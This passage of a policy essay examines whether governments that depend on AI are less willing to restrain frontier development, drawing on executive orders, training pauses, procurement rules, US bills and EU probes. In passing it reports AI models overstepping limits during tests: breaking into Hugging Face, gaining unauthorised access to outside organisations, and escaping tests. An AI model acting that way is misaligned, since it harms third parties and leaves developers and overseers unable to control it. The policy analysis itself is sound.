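Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful new models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

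The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it places no limit on training. Officials could still influence releases informally. In late June, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

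The executive order also promotes government use of frontier models. It directs officials to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the order, and NSA staff use such models.

If hospitals and utilities came to rely on each new model to find flaws before attackers did, a training ban would threaten their supply of new models. They might then lobby against the ban, which would be the clearest example yet of the fourth premise. But the order could just as easily leave them with one good model that they seldom replace.

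### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have almost no frontier development to restrain, so a ban on frontier training in Kenya, for example, would affect nobody. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries.

These governments worry about losing access to the AI they rely on. The June order cut off government users in allied countries without warning, and France's president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this worry with the one over satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis, and decades of alliance hadn't removed that concern.

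Building an independent supply of AI is harder. The EU plans four or five large computing sites with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site owned by the American company SpaceXAI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still needs American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China.

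Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states that start with little or no capability can't afford to train frontier models but can afford to run existing ones on computers they control. Running their own copies would protect them from another American order. They might even gain from a worldwide ban on training models above a set limit. A state that builds its own models now always lags behind the leaders, but it could catch up if the leaders had to stop, as long as the limit was high enough to let it train models as strong as today's.

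These governments could still obstruct a joint halt by refusing inspections. Barnett warns that enough untracked chips in such countries would make a secret training run possible, though large national data centres are easier to inspect than chips scattered among small buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to keep their own copies of openly available models. Those copies would make it harder to withdraw a model that proved dangerous.

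However, dependence on foreign AI can also make a government easier to persuade. The Emirates accepted American conditions to keep access to American technology, and a similar deal could require a country to accept inspections. Barnett suggests basing a halt on an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. A country that relied on either for its AI would find it hard to refuse.

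### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

AI companies have already tried brief pauses in training that keep existing models running. On 30 November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights more secure and its behaviour more reliable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

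Anthropic's released models stayed available, so California's agencies could keep using Claude. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

The two pauses show that a developer can stop training without interrupting the services its customers rely on. They reveal little about governments, since both companies acted voluntarily and could restart when they chose.

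Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company continued this practice, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

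Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. A six-week delay to a new model doesn't force any agency to change its plans, but in a slowdown lasting many years, departments that had budgeted for better models would have to hire staff or cut services instead. Some of their ministers would probably press for the slowdown to end.

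## The case that government use of AI makes restraint easier

A slowdown lasting many years would need officials who could tell whether AI companies were complying. Critics of the argument about dependence doubt that a government will have such officials unless it uses AI itself. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It is about the US federal government and comes from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

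### Why a government might need to use AI

Vaintrob expects advanced AI to change the world faster than officials can follow with their current tools. AI companies and their systems might then take increasingly consequential actions that regulators don't understand or supervise. If the government can't pass and enforce sensible laws, companies will in effect regulate themselves, which makes it more likely that one will release a model nobody can control.

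AI could help officials keep up with AI development. The agency that enforces export controls might use it to check automatically whether companies follow the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre CAISI, might use it to test new models quickly. This would take time, because agencies have to buy the systems, train or hire staff, and reorganise old databases.

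Vaintrob accepts that crises push governments to adopt AI quickly, which is the first premise of the argument about dependence, and treats this as a reason to start adopting AI early. In a crisis, agencies might skip tests and have no time to build their own tools. AI systems will also be more capable by then, and so more dangerous to install untested. If only a few companies still make leading models, the government will have less bargaining power with them.

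Events since 2025 give this reasoning mixed support. Kansas took 29 months to build its new benefits system, so an agency that waits for a crisis may get its AI too late rather than too fast. Suppliers haven't become scarcer either, since the Pentagon once had only Anthropic for classified work and now has several suppliers.

Government use of AI has also grown since Vaintrob wrote. Private employers' job advertisements were then four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. The Pentagon's AI portal alone later reached almost 1.7 million users. But soldiers' use of chatbots does little to help the civilian agencies that would have to police AI companies, and Vaintrob singles out the civilian side of government as especially slow.

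Vaintrob concedes that relying more on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, especially if agencies automate critical work and few suppliers remain. Microsoft may already have this kind of advantage because so much of the government runs on its software. Steady adoption could also make officials less alert to the risks. Government demand would probably attract more investment to AI, which would leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

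Vaintrob therefore recommends backup systems and qualified staff who could step in if the AI failed. Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of outside experts and ready-made tools for a government that adopts AI late anyway. A reader commenting on *The AI Adoption Gap* points out that agencies would still have to adopt those tools during the crisis, with the same approvals, purchasing rules and staff training that slow them down now.

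### The exchange about willingness

In 2025, a forum commenter responding to Vaintrob's paper warned that dependence on AI would make policymakers reluctant to restrict it, and thought the paper had dealt with that risk too briefly. The commenter also thought that governments were already competent enough to write good AI rules and lacked only the willingness, and that hiring technical experts might even make matters worse because they seem to favour regulation less than average.

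Vaintrob replied that restraint needs both competence and willingness, that the US government was not on course to become competent, and that nobody could be confident about how its willingness would change. Vaintrob shared the worry about reluctance, but expected companies to have much more undue influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or bought from only one supplier. In Vaintrob's view, without AI in government, rules on AI would be ineffective or private companies would end up making them. The commenter had also warned that government contracts would speed up AI development by raising companies' revenue. Vaintrob thought this effect was small, because private customers dominate the market.

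Another participant argued that many people oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it, and that they might support more of it if they trusted the government to do it competently. The commenter called this a very indirect route and cited California's SB 1047 as a bill that was written well enough, although Governor Newsom blamed its design when he vetoed it.

The two also disagreed about Microsoft Office. The commenter asked whether its place in so many government procedures would make a ban less likely if it turned out to be dangerous. The other participant thought a government that uses Office would understand its faults better, and doubted that using it would make officials push recklessly for better versions. Both could be right, because the question is about the third premise, that a government protects what it already uses, while the reply is mostly about the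 fourth, that this protection extends to products that don't exist yet.

### The specialists that restraint requires

The evidence supports Vaintrob most clearly on testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a rule requiring companies to have models assessed before release. Such a rule would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The paper adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

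In June 2026, for example, CAISI examined Anthropic's new safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted its order against Fable 5. Without CAISI's specialists, the department would have had to trust the company's own tests or keep the order in place without knowing whether the safeguards worked. Here, though, the government's expertise helped it end a restriction rather than impose one.

A government can also employ people to test AI even if it automates none of its services. Caseworkers at the invented benefits agency might learn that its system mishandles irregular earnings, but they would not learn whether next year's model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Vaintrob's argument is therefore stronger for a few agencies that oversee technology than for government as a whole.

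Under the earlier decision rule, knowledge and dependence could have opposite effects on restraint. In the recession example, stronger evidence, which specialists could supply, raised the harm that ministers counted to $160 million, just above the $150 million cost of switching the system off.

That margin is narrow. If ministers weighted later harm at 0.35 instead of 0.4, it would count for $140 million, and the dependent agency would leave its system on. An agency that could stop for $30 million would still switch its system off. Knowledge can outweigh dependence, but a government with both specialists and good fallback capacity has the most freedom to act. The specialists might also find that the danger is smaller than ministers feared.

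Governments may struggle to hire AI experts. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that matching the companies' technical competence would be very difficult because the companies can use investors' money to pay much higher salaries. Krueger thought the first step was probably to regulate the companies more seriously. If he is right, governments can't wait to act until they are fully competent.

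The Trump administration's change of position in 2026 supports the commenter's emphasis on willingness. Officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in their statements and actions afterwards. The government can't have become much more competent in so short a time, but it had new evidence of what AI could do to computer networks. Vaintrob could answer that security agencies recognised the danger quickly because they had staff who could try such models.

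Companies can influence lawmakers even when the government is dropping their products. In October 2026, as the Pentagon finished removing Claude, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than an existing proposal and argues that it might make dangerous models harder to block. Anthropic's access to lawmakers evidently didn't depend on the Pentagon's need for Claude, which fits Vaintrob's view that a government that lacks expertise is open to influence whether or not it uses much AI.

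### Safety terms in government contracts

A government that buys a lot of AI can make demands of the companies that sell it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy and protect them from lock-in to one supplier. Such terms give an agency some control over its suppliers without any new law.

An executive order that July used the same power to require the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the contract must make the supplier pay to remove the model. A government could write the same clause for a model that fails a safety test. The supplier would then pay part of the cost of dropping the model, and the agency would have less reason to keep a dangerous system.

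Purchasing power has limits, however. Contract terms cover only what the government buys, so a company could sell a different version to everyone else and continue training stronger models. Suppliers can also refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did when it risked an agreement worth up to $200 million to keep two restrictions.

A large customer such as the government can get safer AI only if the officials who negotiate its contracts ask for it, and they may not want to. In a January 2026 order, Defense Secretary Hegseth used the Pentagon's purchasing power to remove suppliers' limits.

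### Governments that AI has harmed

Officials who have suffered from an AI system's mistakes have a reason to regulate it. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft's Copilot while gathering intelligence about fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Copilot invented a past match against West Ham, and the force cited the match in its case for banning the fans from a game in Birmingham. The chief constable first told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that it had. He retired days later, amid wider criticism of the ban.

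Later that month the Home Office announced £115 million for AI in policing, along with a register of the tools that forces use and how they check them. It must have planned most of this before the mistake became public, so the case is weak evidence that harm led to the register. Ministers still expanded police use of AI after the mistake.

Politicians can learn from AI failures elsewhere and be alarmed by them even if their own government doesn't rely on AI. The failure that most visibly moved Congress in 2026 harmed a company, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during a test. On 23 July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Baeza Garcia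 (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also order a shutdown or restrictions.

### The proposals in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

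| Proposal | Who would test models | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restraining frontier development. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

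In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 earlier bills had reached the House floor. The same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

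The sponsors' stated reasons have little to do with using AI in government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff cites developers' loss of control over AI agents and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. He had gained some competence in AI by spending four years learning from researchers and companies, many of them in California, rather than by automating a government office.

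### The European investigations

The European Union can already enforce its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers under the Act, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first test concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

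The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. An office without specialists could hardly have judged the documents, which again supports Vaintrob's view that regulators need expertise.

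Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission might still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If the exemption holds, Europe will find it easier to restrain a model's release than what its developer does with it beforehand. An AI that escaped its developer's control during training or testing might then fall outside the rules when it was most dangerous.

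### Why the political record doesn't settle the question

Adopting AI doesn't make restraint impossible, since the US and the EU are both trying to use more AI while they consider restrictions on it. The US executive order of June 2026 promotes frontier models for network defence, and in October 2025 the European Commission published a strategy to spread AI through industry and public services.

The argument about dependence is the weaker claim that governments restrain AI less than they would if they did not rely on it. Without that reliance, Congress might have passed a law in 2025, the SAFE AI Act might take effect in six months instead of 18, or the Commission might have opened its investigations in the summer.

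Both governments had earlier held back from regulating AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the US federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it was concerned that too much regulation would discourage development. International AI summits also turned from safety towards investment and adoption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Those uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so the delay would postpone obligations for governments as well as companies.

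Reliance on AI for growth, ordinary opposition to regulation, and fear of falling behind China could each explain some of this caution. The Commission's explanation was that the technical standards were not ready. No official cited what would be lost by switching off a government system.

The members of Congress proposing the strictest rules also depend little on AI, since they don't pay benefits or defend military networks. The Pentagon, which relies on AI more, fought its supplier's limits. But the executive branch has supported some oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An audit hardly affects the government's own users, so it doesn't test what officials would do if a restriction disrupted their work.

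A better test would be which agencies lobby against the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. If the agencies most dependent on AI opposed the limits and similar agencies with good fallback capacity did not, that would be much stronger evidence for the argument than the date Congress passes a bill.

### Keeping adoption and oversight apart

If dependence on AI mainly affects the officials who run a service, a government can give someone else the power to restrict AI. Vaintrob recommends exploring ways to separate the incentives of the people who buy AI from those of the people who regulate AI companies. The United States has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their safety. The government broke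 it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010.

The current American proposals only partly follow this principle. All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The June executive order gives a similar double role to the NSA, which uses frontier models and decides which ones the order covers. A regulator outside both agencies would have less reason to worry about sales or losing access to models, though it might have more trouble getting classified information and skilled staff.

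Legislators can also control the government's own use of AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led Senator Schiff to start drafting limits in March 2026, according to a news report republished by his office (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The resulting HALO Act would let Congress set the limits, rather than leaving them to a supplier's contract. It would put safety requirements for lethal strikes and domestic surveillance into law (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). It would also bar the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons and protect staff who report misuse of AI, according to a copy of the office's announcement.

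A stricter version would require legislators to approve each major government AI system before an agency installs it. In the invented country, the benefits agency would have to tell parliament how many claims its remaining staff could decide by hand and what it would cost to stop using the system. Parliament could approve the system on condition that the agency kept enough caseworkers to run a basic service. Parliament would still know little about frontier models, but it could prevent some of the dependence that later makes restraint harder.

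Approval takes time, and 550,000 households were waiting for decisions when the agency bought its system. Any such law would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which agencies might use routinely. San Francisco's 2019 surveillance law required the city's elected supervisors to approve new police tools, but in 2024 voters, worried about crime, let the police use a tool for up to a year before seeking approval. An emergency approval that lapsed after a few months would limit this problem only if the agency kept enough caseworkers to do the work without the system once the approval expired.
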